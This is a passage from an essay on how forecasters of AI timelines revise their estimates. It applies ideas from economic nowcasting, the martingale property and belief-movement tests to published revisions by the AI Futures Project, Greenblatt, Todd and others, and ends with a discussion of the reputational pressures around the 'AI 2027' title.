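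Bańbura and her co-authors illustrated the approach with the euro area's GDP in the last quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis. Nearly every figure looks terrible in such a quarter, and a commentator could blame the falling estimate on any of them. The method attributes the fall to a release only to the extent that the release was worse than the model had predicted from earlier ones.

### Why the method needs a fixed model

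The sum works only if the same model produces both estimates, because the model supplies both the weights and the forecasts that define the news. If an economist re-estimates the model between two releases, her GDP estimate can change without any news. She then has to run the old data through both versions of the model and report the difference separately. Bańbura and colleagues also set aside revisions to past data, which need a separate entry.

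The AI Futures Project's reasons for its April 2026 revision mix all of these.

| Reason | Equivalent in nowcasting |
|---|---|
| The group switched to version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon test | Revision of past data |
| METR tested Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | News, if the results differed from the forecast |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened the doubling time | Re-estimation of the model |
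| Kokotajlo lowered the horizon that AC requires | Change to the model by judgement |

Only the new test results could count as news in the economists' sense. The other causes may be good reasons to revise, but a forecaster can't calculate their contributions from the size of a surprise.

Economists can also estimate the weights from many past quarters in which they eventually learned the true figure. No AC has ever arrived, so AI forecasters have to judge how much weight to give a time horizon or a revenue figure.

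A result can also move a timeline even when it matches expectations. In the earlier example of a tunnel with two stages, the median total was twelve years because either stage might take ten. If the digging takes two years, exactly its median, the median total falls to four because the digging can no longer cause a very long delay. Greenblatt likewise says his own forecast would have become shorter even if one important kind of acceleration had begun just when he expected.

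Forecasters can still borrow the economists' habit of writing down an expected value before each release. In August 2025 Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. By spring 2026 he estimated that they had doubled roughly every 3.5 months (106 days) in 2025. Because he had published his earlier expectation, readers can see that the later results surprised him.

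### Overlapping evidence

Causes often overlap, and when they do, adding up their separate effects exaggerates the total. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their doubling times partly because of METR's new test version and the newly tested models, which are also separate items on the group's April list. A forecaster should divide the revision either by evidence or by model input, because a list that mixes the two counts some evidence twice.

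Claude Opus 4.6 appears on the list in two ways. Its test result supported a faster doubling time, and Kokotajlo was impressed enough by the model to lower the horizon he thought AC would need. Making both changes is reasonable if he noticed abilities that the test misses. But if he was impressed mainly by its skill at long coding tasks, which the test already measures, he counted the same evidence twice.

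The nowcasting formula shows how large this error can be. Suppose each of two test results would get a weight of 0.5 on its own, and their surprises are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.8. Both results come in one unit above the forecast. A forecaster who adds their separate effects moves her estimate by 1 unit. The correct weights are 0.5 / (1 + 0.8), or 0.28 each, so she should move it by 0.56. If the results arrive a week apart, the first moves the estimate by 0.5 and the second by 0.06, so one release may get most of the credit only because it came out first, even though both are equally informative.

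Greenblatt warns against another kind of double counting. AI speeds up AI progress as it becomes more useful to researchers, but his forecast already assumed that progress would get faster as AI approached full automation. This speedup therefore justifies earlier dates only if AI became useful sooner than he had expected.

### The influence of other people

Other people's opinions can be evidence, especially if they know something the forecaster doesn't. The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expect automated research soon. It reasons that if nobody at those companies expected AC by 2029, that would be good reason to doubt it, so the expectations of those who do must count slightly in its favour. It also notes that many other researchers expect AC later.

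Kokotajlo's uplift estimate gives a rough measure of how much his peers influenced his forecast. The staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he chose five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. In the simple model, that difference shifts the forecast by about six months. Some of the difference may reflect his own doubts about the surveys, so six months is closer to a maximum for peer influence.

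Deference makes agreement among the three less informative. Kokotajlo's estimate of present uplift also draws on a private estimate by Greenblatt, so an outsider who treats their forecasts as independent counts Greenblatt's opinion twice. Each of them could help by publishing the number he would have given before hearing from the others.

In 2022, Cotra described a subtler influence from her social circle. Most people in it already expected transformative AI soon, and she had constantly heard that her dates were too late but almost never that they were too early. She admitted to being less curious than she should have been about objections from economists and others who expected slower progress. But she also had a reason to revise too little, because a large revision would make her earlier forecast look less reasonable. She didn't know how to correct for these pressures, and they may not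 cancel out.

### Reasons that come after the number

A forecaster may also move her date first and find the reasons later. An explicit model doesn't prevent this, because she can keep adjusting the inputs until it gives the date she already favours. One forecaster recalled replacing the inputs in Cotra's original spreadsheet with ones that seemed more accurate to him, and getting a median of about 2030 instead of 2050. A critic asked why anyone should believe the inputs came first if the same model could support either date. The forecaster replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round, but nobody else can check this without a dated record of the inputs.

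In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but acknowledged that they might still have favoured their existing views without realising it. They also disclosed that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs. This possible bias matters for Kokotajlo's argument that the agreement between his three methods justifies more confidence, because he chose the inputs to all three. Someone who already expects AC in late 2027 may make guesses that lead there each time.

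Forecasters can guard against this by saving each input, with its reason, before running the model. If a median has moved 18 months and the listed causes explain only 12 of them when run through the model, they should record the other six as unexplained. Attributing those six months to the known causes would hide the part of the revision that most needs checking.

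## How to test whether a series of revisions is reasonable

A forecaster can give a good reason for every revision and still revise badly. If she moves her forecast earlier five times in a row, she may have encountered five real surprises, or she may be reacting too slowly to something she should have noticed at the start. Statistical tests can sometimes distinguish these cases, but they need far more timeline data than any AI forecaster has published.

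### Why the expected change is zero

The tests start from the martingale property, that a forecaster's probability for an event with a fixed definition and date equals the average of its possible later values. The proof is short. Suppose she will learn one of several pieces of news, e₁, e₂ and so on, and will then update by Bayes' rule. Her average later probability of the event A is:

Σ P(eᵢ) × P(A | eᵢ) = Σ P(A and eᵢ) = P(A)

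The right-hand side is her probability today. If she expects to be at 50% next month on average, she should already be at 50%.

A forecaster may still know which direction her estimate will probably move. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes passengers on a river boat who face an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so they put their chance of dying at 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise this estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see one and lower it to zero. The estimate will probably rise, but the expected change is zero because the less likely fall is four times as large.

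The average also limits how far a probability is likely to rise. A forecaster should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that her probability will rise to at least x times its current value. If she is at 10% and thinks there is a 60% chance that she will later be at 20% or more, her average later probability is at least 12%, so she should be at 12% or more now.

This limit creates a problem for people waiting for a particular kind of evidence. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe below 0.1%, but would raise her estimate above 1% if the argument appeared in a leading scientific journal. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of that, her current estimate should already be above 0.1%.

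A forecaster can run the same check on how she has said she would respond to future evidence. The tunnel forecaster wrote that she would raise the chance of an opening by the end of 2029 from 32% to about 50% if digging ends by June 2028. Suppose she also thinks there is a 60% chance that digging will end by then. That case contributes 30 points to her current 32%, which leaves two points for the 40% chance that digging ends later, so her forecast would have to fall to 5% in that case. But she wrote that even a long breakdown would lower it only to about 20%, so at least one of her numbers has to change.

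Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. He had published estimates of a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about 8%, so his estimates implied that he would put the risk at about 8% once the systems had arrived. He realised he expected to be much more worried than that, and concluded that 5% was too low.

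### When a later opinion deserves no weight now

Carlsmith's correction treats his future opinion as better than his present one. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a general rule of this kind in 1984, which he called reflection:

P now(A | P later(A) = x) = x

In other words, a forecaster should give the event a probability of x today, assuming that she will later give it x. Averaging over the possible values of x gives the martingale property again.

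A standard counterexample, from the philosopher William Talbott, involves forgetting. Someone who has just eaten spaghetti is certain she had it for dinner tonight. A year from now she will have forgotten, and will estimate the probability from how often she eats spaghetti, perhaps at 10%. She shouldn't lower her probability to 10% now. Carlsmith adds the example of a person with a flying phobia who knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane.

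Reflection is therefore a good rule only if the forecaster expects her later self to know more, to have forgotten nothing relevant and to reason at least as well as she does now. Carlsmith thinks his future self usually meets this standard on AI, because he will have seen systems that he can only imagine today. He accepts that the rule also applies if his future self turns out to be less afraid. A forecaster who expects to overreact to the next model release has a reason not to change her forecast in advance, but she should also plan to discount her excitement when it comes.

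### Comparing movement with uncertainty

To judge a single revision, a reader has to know how strong the evidence was. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test that needs only the probabilities themselves. It compares two quantities:

Movement = Σ (later probability − earlier probability)², summed over all the revisions

Uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start, minus p(1 − p) at the end

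Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. A forecaster who keeps changing her mind should be learning something and therefore becoming more certain. If she is coherent, her movement equals, on average, the reduction in her uncertainty.

Suppose she gives an event 30%, then 40%, then 60%, then 50%.

| Revision | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
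|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 60% to 50% | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

She has moved three times and is less certain than when she began, so her excess movement is positive.

The equality follows from the martingale property. For one revision from p to q, the movement minus the uncertainty reduction simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). A coherent forecaster's q equals p on average, so this difference, the excess movement, is zero on average. Excess movement is positive when a probability above 50% falls or a probability below 50% rises. A large positive total over many questions means that the forecaster's probabilities keep returning towards 50%, probably because she pushed them too far from it.

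A single series of revisions is very little evidence of whether a forecaster is reasonable. Suppose someone tosses two coins, one after the other, and a forecaster gives the probability that both land heads. She starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to zero and her movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, she goes to 50% and then to zero or 100%, and her movement is 5/16. Her uncertainty reduction is 3/16 in every case. She makes no mistakes, yet her movement is too low or too high in every possible series and equals her uncertainty reduction only on average.

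A coherent forecaster can produce an erratic series. Augenblick and Rabin prove in their 2019 working paper that if she starts at 50% and continues until the outcome is known, her total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.07. Each swing between 40% and 60% adds only 0.04, so she would need dozens of swings before anyone could reject her forecasts on that basis. No single series can show that a forecaster moves too little. For a collection of series, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only if the total movement is at least 3.

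The test also fails for a series of dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values could be very likely for some coherent person. Dates lack the fixed zero-to-one scale of probabilities, so whether a ten-year move is large depends on how uncertain the forecaster was. To test a series of average dates, a reader would also need the variance of each distribution, which forecasters almost never publish. A series of medians is even harder to test because a median isn't a martingale.

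### What the test finds

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large collections of probabilities. The last column shows the average movement divided by the average uncertainty reduction, which should be about 1 for a coherent source.

| Source | Size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a website that calculates each baseball team's chance of winning during a game | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
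| Betfair, a betting market, during sports events | 286,257 events | 1.05 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. This seems to be a stable habit, because the people with the most excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have the most in the second half. The correlation between the two halves was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who made an above-average number of forecasts. The betting market was close to the ideal, and its ratio fell to 1.01 once the researchers removed very small trades.

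The baseball result shows that a sensible method can fail the test. FanGraphs estimates a team's chances from past games that reached a similar situation. If it uses a detail at one moment and ignores it at the next, it loses information that a coherent forecaster would keep. Its probabilities can still be well calibrated, so that teams given a 70% chance win about 70% of the time.

A ratio above 1 can mean either that the forecaster overreacts to news or that she forgets earlier evidence. Underreacting, or reading new evidence as support for an existing view, usually gives a ratio below 1. Overreaction and underreaction can also cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial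 markets. Someone forecasting AI progress with this habit might revise after every minor model release, then move too little after a major discovery, and still have a ratio near 1.

### Economists who revise too slowly

When a forecaster revises too slowly, her earlier revisions predict her later ones. Suppose a piece of news should move her from 20% to 40%, but she closes only half of the remaining gap each month. She goes to 30%, then 35%, then 37.5%, and anyone who sees her first step can predict the next two. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) looked for this pattern by testing whether revisions to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices were correlated with earlier revisions. The correlation would have been zero if the forecasters had used all the information in their own past forecasts, but it was positive in 50 of 51 tests.

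Later work distinguishes individual forecasts from the average forecast. In 2015, Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko compared revisions in the average forecast with the errors that remained afterwards. When the average inflation forecast rose, it usually hadn't risen enough. In 2020, Pedro Bordalo and colleagues looked at individual forecasters in similar surveys and mostly found the reverse, with the typical forecaster raising a forecast too far.

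The two findings are compatible because forecasters have different information. Suppose a hundred economists expect inflation of 2%, and the true figure will be 3%. Each sees a different hint, and the hints average 3%. Because any single hint is unreliable, each economist sensibly moves only halfway towards her own. The average forecast rises to 2.5%, which is still too low, and will rise again as the information spreads. The average forecast can therefore seem slow to adjust when every individual is reasonable, or even when most of them overreact.

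Similarly, if the median forecast from a survey of AI researchers or a forecasting platform moves earlier several years in a row, that is only weak evidence that any one participant revised their forecasts unreasonably.

A series of forecasts for one event is often too short to test. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) pools the revisions from several events to make the test more powerful. Pooling would help less with AI timelines, because the same news affects a forecaster's dates for coding automation, research automation and later milestones.

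### Small, frequent updates

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examines which revision habits are associated with accuracy, using data from 515 people in a four-year forecasting tournament with 481 questions about world politics. They worked alone and could update their forecasts whenever they liked. To avoid finding patterns by chance, the researchers measured each person's habits on half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half.

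They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast, 0.5 for saying 50% on a yes-or-no question and 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. The table shows the scores their model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is low, average or high on one habit and average on the others. Low and high mean one standard deviation below and above average.

| Habit | Low | Average | High |
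|---|---|---|---|
| Different forecasts per question | 1.1: score 0.39 | 1.7: score 0.36 | 2.8: score 0.33 |
| Size of each update | 10 points: score 0.33 | 20 points: score 0.36 | 31 points: score 0.39 |
| Share of entries that repeat the previous forecast | 1%: score 0.35 | 19%: score 0.36 | 37%: score 0.37 |

The best forecasters made frequent, small updates. Superforecasters, the top 2% each season, later averaged about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time. People who made small updates came close to passing Augenblick and Rabin's test, while those who made large ones had by far the most excess movement.

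People who made small updates were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Their accuracy therefore doesn't imply that a forecaster should shrink her updates. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if their updates had been larger or smaller, they found that making the updates 20–30% larger would have improved scores slightly, by 0.3%. People who updated often, by contrast, were no more accurate than others at first but were clearly more accurate by the end.

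There is some evidence that making smaller, more frequent updates itself improves accuracy. The researchers randomly gave about half of the participants an hour of forecasting training. According to Scientific American, the trained group then made smaller and more frequent updates and was more accurate. But Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller updates explain about 29% of the benefit of training, with a plausible range from 9% to 55%, and are less sure that frequency explains any of it.

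Half of the tournament's questions lasted less than 81 days. Someone forecasting AI over decades gets relevant news less often, so she has less reason to update that often. But the result suggests that publishing a new number once a year, with a large jump each time, is a poor way to forecast.

### Measuring one's own noise

Some revisions reflect only the day the forecaster answered. In 2022 Cotra wrote that her probabilities from two years earlier had bounced around a lot, and that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on another day or if the question had been framed differently.

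This sort of noise is a large part of ordinary forecasting error. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog post about a 2021 paper by Ville Satopää and colleagues, reports that most known methods of making forecasts more accurate do so by reducing noise. Training reduces it a little, and working in a team reduces it a lot.

The tunnel forecaster's record includes a second attempt, made a few days after the first. Repeating several questions in this way lets her measure her noise. She should choose a quiet week, because real news would also change her answers. If d is the difference between her two answers to a question and n is the number of questions, the typical size of the noise in a single answer is:

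σ = √(Σ d² / 2n)

Suppose her answers to five questions differ by 5, 6, 2, 8 and 3 percentage points. The squares add up to 138, so σ is √13.8, or about 3.7 points. A revision compares two noisy answers, so its noise is √2 times as large, or 5.3 points. She should hesitate to look for a cause for any revision smaller than about ten points. Greenblatt's rise from 15% to 26% in spring 2026 would barely exceed that threshold for a forecaster with this much noise. Averaging four independent answers instead of giving one would halve the noise.

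Noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the expected excess movement of every revision, so a noisy forecaster appears to overreact in these tests. For noise to explain the volunteers' 20% excess, their answers would have needed a typical error of 13 percentage points when the right answer was 50%. Augenblick and Rabin found an error of that size implausibly large.

Noise can hide slow revision in Nordhaus's test. An answer that is too high by accident is usually followed by a lower one, so noise tends to make successive revisions go in opposite directions, whereas slow revision tends to make them go in the same direction. A forecaster who is both noisy and slow could therefore show no correlation between revisions and pass the test.

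### The chart of April 2026

In April 2026 a forecaster published an online chart showing how individuals' AGI forecasts had changed since 2023. Unlike most surveys, it follows the same people over time. It includes only people who had made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty.

The chart's data can show the direction of a large change but are too rough to measure a small one reliably. The chart's author accepted a wide range of definitions of AGI, from a superhuman coder to AI that can do 99% of remote work, and some people had changed their definition between forecasts. He assigned every forecast to one of four dates, so a forecast from August 2025 appears under "late 2025". He also had to guess many of the 80% intervals because people had reported their uncertainty in different ways.

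In 2023 and 2024, most of the people tracked moved their forecasts earlier. Most of those who revised during 2025 moved theirs later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026, including the author, moved theirs earlier.

Shared news can lead many forecasters to revise in the same direction without any of them making an error, even though the pattern looks like herding. Suppose ten forecasters revise, each equally likely to move earlier or later. If their sources of information are separate, the chance that all ten move earlier is about one in a thousand. If they all read the same news and interpret it the same way, the chance is one in two, and their ten revisions provide about as much evidence as one. The forecasters shared plenty of news that winter, including Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's faster estimate of the time-horizon trend. Some of them also read and deferred to one another.

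The martingale property rules out only a shift that the forecasters could have predicted on average beforehand. To show that the shift violated this property, a reader would need to find someone who had good reason in January to expect the coming news to favour short timelines. The chart also leaves out people who saw the same news and decided not to revise.

Its author thought that other people's revisions suggested how he might soon revise his own forecast, so he should revise it immediately. This would be sensible if AI forecasters are as slow to revise as the economists in Nordhaus's data. But the chart shows that anyone who had followed the trend at the end of 2025 would have moved their forecast to a later date, just before everyone moved theirs to earlier dates.

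### Were the forecasts too slow?

Forecasts that have already resolved are better evidence of slow updating. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared about 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. He was the only person on the April chart whose forecast had moved earlier over the course of 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
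|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
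| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind, and that AI experts did better but were still too slow. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Events they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

Of his own formal forecasts that he scored, three fell within his stated range and two were much too low. If these were 80% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. Both misses were also on mathematics and coding benchmarks, which tend to improve together, so they are closer to one mistake than two. The evidence of slow updating comes mostly from the number of different groups that erred in the same direction.

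"Almost everyone" is too strong, though. In the survey Epoch AI reviewed, the typical prediction was far too low on only one of the four benchmarks discussed earlier. Overall progress has also been slower than in *AI 2027*, although AI revenue has grown faster.

Todd attributes his misses to not knowing, early in 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend. He often chose a figure halfway between the two, which is the correct average for someone who thinks the two trends equally likely, even though it is bound to be wrong. Being too slow once therefore doesn't prove that he reasoned badly. Staying halfway after another year of fast progress would have been a mistake, but he reports that he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

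### Did the November revisions come months late?

Mowshowitz accuses forecasters of this kind of delay. He argues on thezvi that METR's November 2026 report mostly confirmed what was already public. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. In another document, it had put the acceleration on its capabilities index at about 1.7x, not far below METR's 1.9x. Mowshowitz says he needed only a small revision in November because he had already made the large ones.

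Under the martingale property, this charge depends on how likely the new evidence was beforehand. Suppose that in October a forecaster gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. She would have moved to 60% if METR confirmed the doubling, and to 15% if it didn't. Those numbers are coherent only if she thought confirmation had an 11% chance, because 0.11 × 60 + 0.89 × 15 is about 20. If the public evidence had already made confirmation 50% likely, she should have been at 37.5% in October, and almost half of her November revision was overdue.

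Kokotajlo's forecast passes this check. With his inputs, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as METR's finding implied, so a big revision was the right response. Mowshowitz must be objecting that 4% was too low, which is a criticism of the August forecast, not of how Kokotajlo updated it.

That criticism is partly fair. Todd's scoring suggests that company leaders' claims had been a decent guide, allowing for some delay, so forecasters probably gave them too little weight. But a company that wants investors would probably claim fast progress whether or not it was happening, so its claims are weak evidence. METR had no such motive and saw internal data. The estimate for Opus 5.5 also came out after the August forecasts.

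The publication dates also exaggerate the delay. The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts every few months, and some of its members may have started to change their forecasts in September. A forecaster who wants to answer Mowshowitz would need a dated number from between the two updates. Mowshowitz would need one too to support his claim that he changed his forecast earlier than others, since hindsight bias could also affect his memory.

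He also warns on thezvi that some people may now be going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. If forecasters were slow to revise in the past, the best guess is that they still haven't moved enough, but if they overreact to dramatic reports, they have probably moved too far. Their next few revisions should hint at which is happening.

### What Kokotajlo's series can show

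Kokotajlo has the longest public record of AGI medians, but it is a short series for one event that hasn't happened. Since January 2025 his median has moved later four times in a row and then earlier three times in a row. These runs resemble the slow revision that Nordhaus found, but a series with at most one reversal would occur 11% of the time even if each move were equally likely to continue or reverse the one before. Two of the moves towards later dates may just be rounding, and without them the figure is 31%. Medians also drift later when nothing happens, which makes a run of later dates more likely even for a perfect forecaster.

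His probabilities are easier to interpret. His chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 went from 25% to 23% in August 2026, and then to somewhere between 35% and 65% in November. The total movement is between 0.01 and 0.18, compared with the minimum of 3 that Augenblick and Rabin recommend. Greenblatt's series for full automation by the end of 2028 went from 25% to 15% and back to 26%, a total movement of 0.02. Both series are much too short to test.

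Even the large change since 2018 isn't clear evidence of a mistake. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave roughly human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. If he now gives it 90%, his estimate has tripled, and a coherent forecaster in 2018 could have given a rise that large up to a one in three chance.

The record shows that he has moved his timeline both earlier and later. A reader could better judge whether he updates well by collecting his forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue and other things that resolve within a year. A few dozen of these, each with several dated revisions, could provide enough movement for a real test.

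## Why forecasters publish their revisions and how readers take them

A forecaster can keep a complete record and test her revisions privately. Publishing them takes extra work and gives critics something to quote. The few people who publish revisions to their AI timelines have given several reasons for doing so.

### Reasons for publishing

Greenblatt posted his new dates late in 2025 partly because some people seemed to think his timelines had shifted a lot. He thought they had changed only moderately, by about two years. He also wanted a record because he found it interesting to see how his views changed over time. One reader suggested that he add an update every year.

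The AI Futures Project had a more urgent reason to explain its revisions in January 2026, because several newspapers had misreported its forecasts. Its forecasters also noticed that other readers were struggling to follow how their views and their model's output had changed. They published a history of their old medians, often quoting what they had said at the time.

In April the AI Futures Project's medians moved earlier after about a year of moving later. The subtitle of its update was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and the group tentatively planned to publish a new forecast every quarter. A regular schedule helps readers because a forecaster who publishes only when her view has changed a lot makes it seem to move more than it does. Few forecasters would write a post just to report little change, but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* opened with the news that the group's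 timelines hadn't changed much. Kokotajlo's own median for full coding automation had still moved by about seven months.

Publishing also lets other people find mistakes. On AXRP, Lifland credits Peter Johnson, an outside reader, and the blogger titotal with pointing out problems in the group's April 2025 model. He thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting in general, but the group adjusted the model in response to some of the specific criticisms.

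A public record makes it harder for forecasters to change a date without explaining why. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares two of Musk's forecasts. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus accuses him of quietly pushing back the date, and says Musk ignored his offer of a million-dollar bet both times.

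The later date doesn't prove that Musk reasoned badly. If his 2024 guess was a median and he assumed a constant hazard rate, there was almost a 40% chance that the event wouldn't happen by August 2026. The two statements also describe slightly different events. But without an explanation of why the first date passed without the event, readers can't tell whether he learned anything from it.

### The risk of sticking to a published number

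Greenblatt saw one serious disadvantage in posting his numbers: he might anchor himself to them. He expects the forecasts of someone who updates as much as he should to move around and be somewhat incoherent over time. His old views should look confused to him later, and publishing them could make him reluctant to move away from them.

In *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018), the economists Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann asked participants to estimate an unknown quantity and gave them useful information about it. Participants who had to state an estimate before seeing the information used it less than the others did. Those who answered early had little reason to care about their first estimate. The effect could be larger for someone who has defended a date in interviews and has more to lose by changing it, but the experiment didn't test that.

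Having to answer to other people may help or harm a forecaster, depending on when she learns that she will have to. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that people thought most self-critically when they knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. People who had already committed to a position were more likely to look for ways to defend it.

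This is another reason for a fixed schedule. A forecaster who knows in January that she will have to explain a new estimate in April can collect evidence with that in mind. She should also write down the new estimate before she looks at the old one, so that she can compare them in her post without the old estimate influencing the new one.

### How concern for reputation can distort revisions

A forecaster may know exactly what she believes and still publish a different forecast to look competent. Economists have built several models of this behaviour.

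Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, start from the fact that clients see a forecaster's revisions long before the outcome. A well-informed forecaster gets close to the right answer early, so she has little to revise. A badly informed one can imitate her by publishing smaller revisions than his estimates justify. Suppose good forecasters of unemployment typically revise by 0.2 percentage points and bad ones by 0.8. A bad forecaster whose estimate has risen by 0.8 points might publish a rise of only 0.4, accepting a larger error at the end to look better until the outcome is known, which in AI forecasting could take decades.

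In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole consider a manager who invests in a project over several years and wants people to think he learns fast. At first he overreacts to new information to show that he is well informed. Later, a big change in his investment would reveal that his earlier decisions were wrong, so he adjusts it too little.

In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen explain why a forecaster might stay close to what everyone else expects. Suppose the common view is that inflation will be 2%, and a forecaster gets private information pointing to 4%. She considers the two equally reliable, so her honest forecast is 3%. If she publishes it, clients who trust her can work out that her information pointed to 4%, and they will later judge the quality of that information by comparing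 4% with the outcome.

She expects the outcome to be 3%, so she would prefer them to think her hint was 3%. An honest forecaster with that hint would publish 2.5%, so she publishes 2.5% too. If μ is the common view, s is her hint and w is the weight the hint deserves, the two forecasts are:

Honest: μ + w(s − μ)

Shaded: μ + w²(s − μ)

Clients who understand this incentive will stop taking her number at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that her forecasts then give only rough information, though they are no longer systematically too close to the common view. In a contest that only the most accurate forecaster can win, the incentive reverses, and forecasters exaggerate how much they differ from the common view.

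The evidence for these models is mixed. Ehrbeck and Waldmann tested theirs on forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills. If forecasters were imitating the most able among them, their biases should have resembled the habits of accurate forecasters. The biases instead resembled the habits of inaccurate forecasters, so Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their model and thought ordinary psychological error fitted the data better.

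Studies of forecasters' careers give more support to reputation as an explanation. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. Owen Lamont (2002) found that economic forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. Both studies compared forecasts with those of other forecasters, so they don't directly test Prendergast and Stole's claim about changes to one's own earlier decisions.

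Nobody seems to have run such a test on AI timelines, though Cotra admitted that protecting her earlier forecast gave her a reason to revise too little. The AI Futures Project wants governments to slow AI down, which gives it a reason to keep its dates early, but it published later and later dates for most of 2025. This is modest evidence that it was reporting what its forecasters believed.

### The title of *AI 2027*

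When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. On AXRP, Lifland explains that everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely. The group mentioned its uncertainty several times in the scenario and wrote two endings partly because it worried that a single ending would make it look too sure.

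Alexander presented the forecast less carefully at launch. In a summary on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that "we think" AI would pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. That passage gives no probability for either event. The post does mention that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, but readers have to know what that implies.

Critics of the title have a good case. Many more people see a title than read a supplement on forecasting methods, and a year on its own looks like a prediction. The group knew before publication that its lead author's median had moved past 2027. It also benefited from the attention, which Lifland says was around the 90th percentile of his expectations. US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview.

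Lifland accepts that the name made people focus on the date more than the group had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn 2027 wasn't the median forecast. He still thinks the overall effect was good, because many readers came to believe that very capable AI could arrive soon. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the critics, because a title such as *AI 2027: One Possible Future* might have had much the same effect, and it would have made the later revisions look less like a retreat.

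### From "around 2030" to a "delay"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo agreed on X that progress was somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. He wrote that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario and had since lengthened a bit, and gave his current view as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, argued that the project should change its branding if its authors now expected 2030.

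The two sides were comparing 2030 with different years. The forecast had slipped by three years in seven months counting from the year in the title, but by about two counting from Kokotajlo's median at publication, and he had already announced most of that two-year slip in August. Krishnan's suggestion was still reasonable, because readers who knew only the title could not have made the second comparison.

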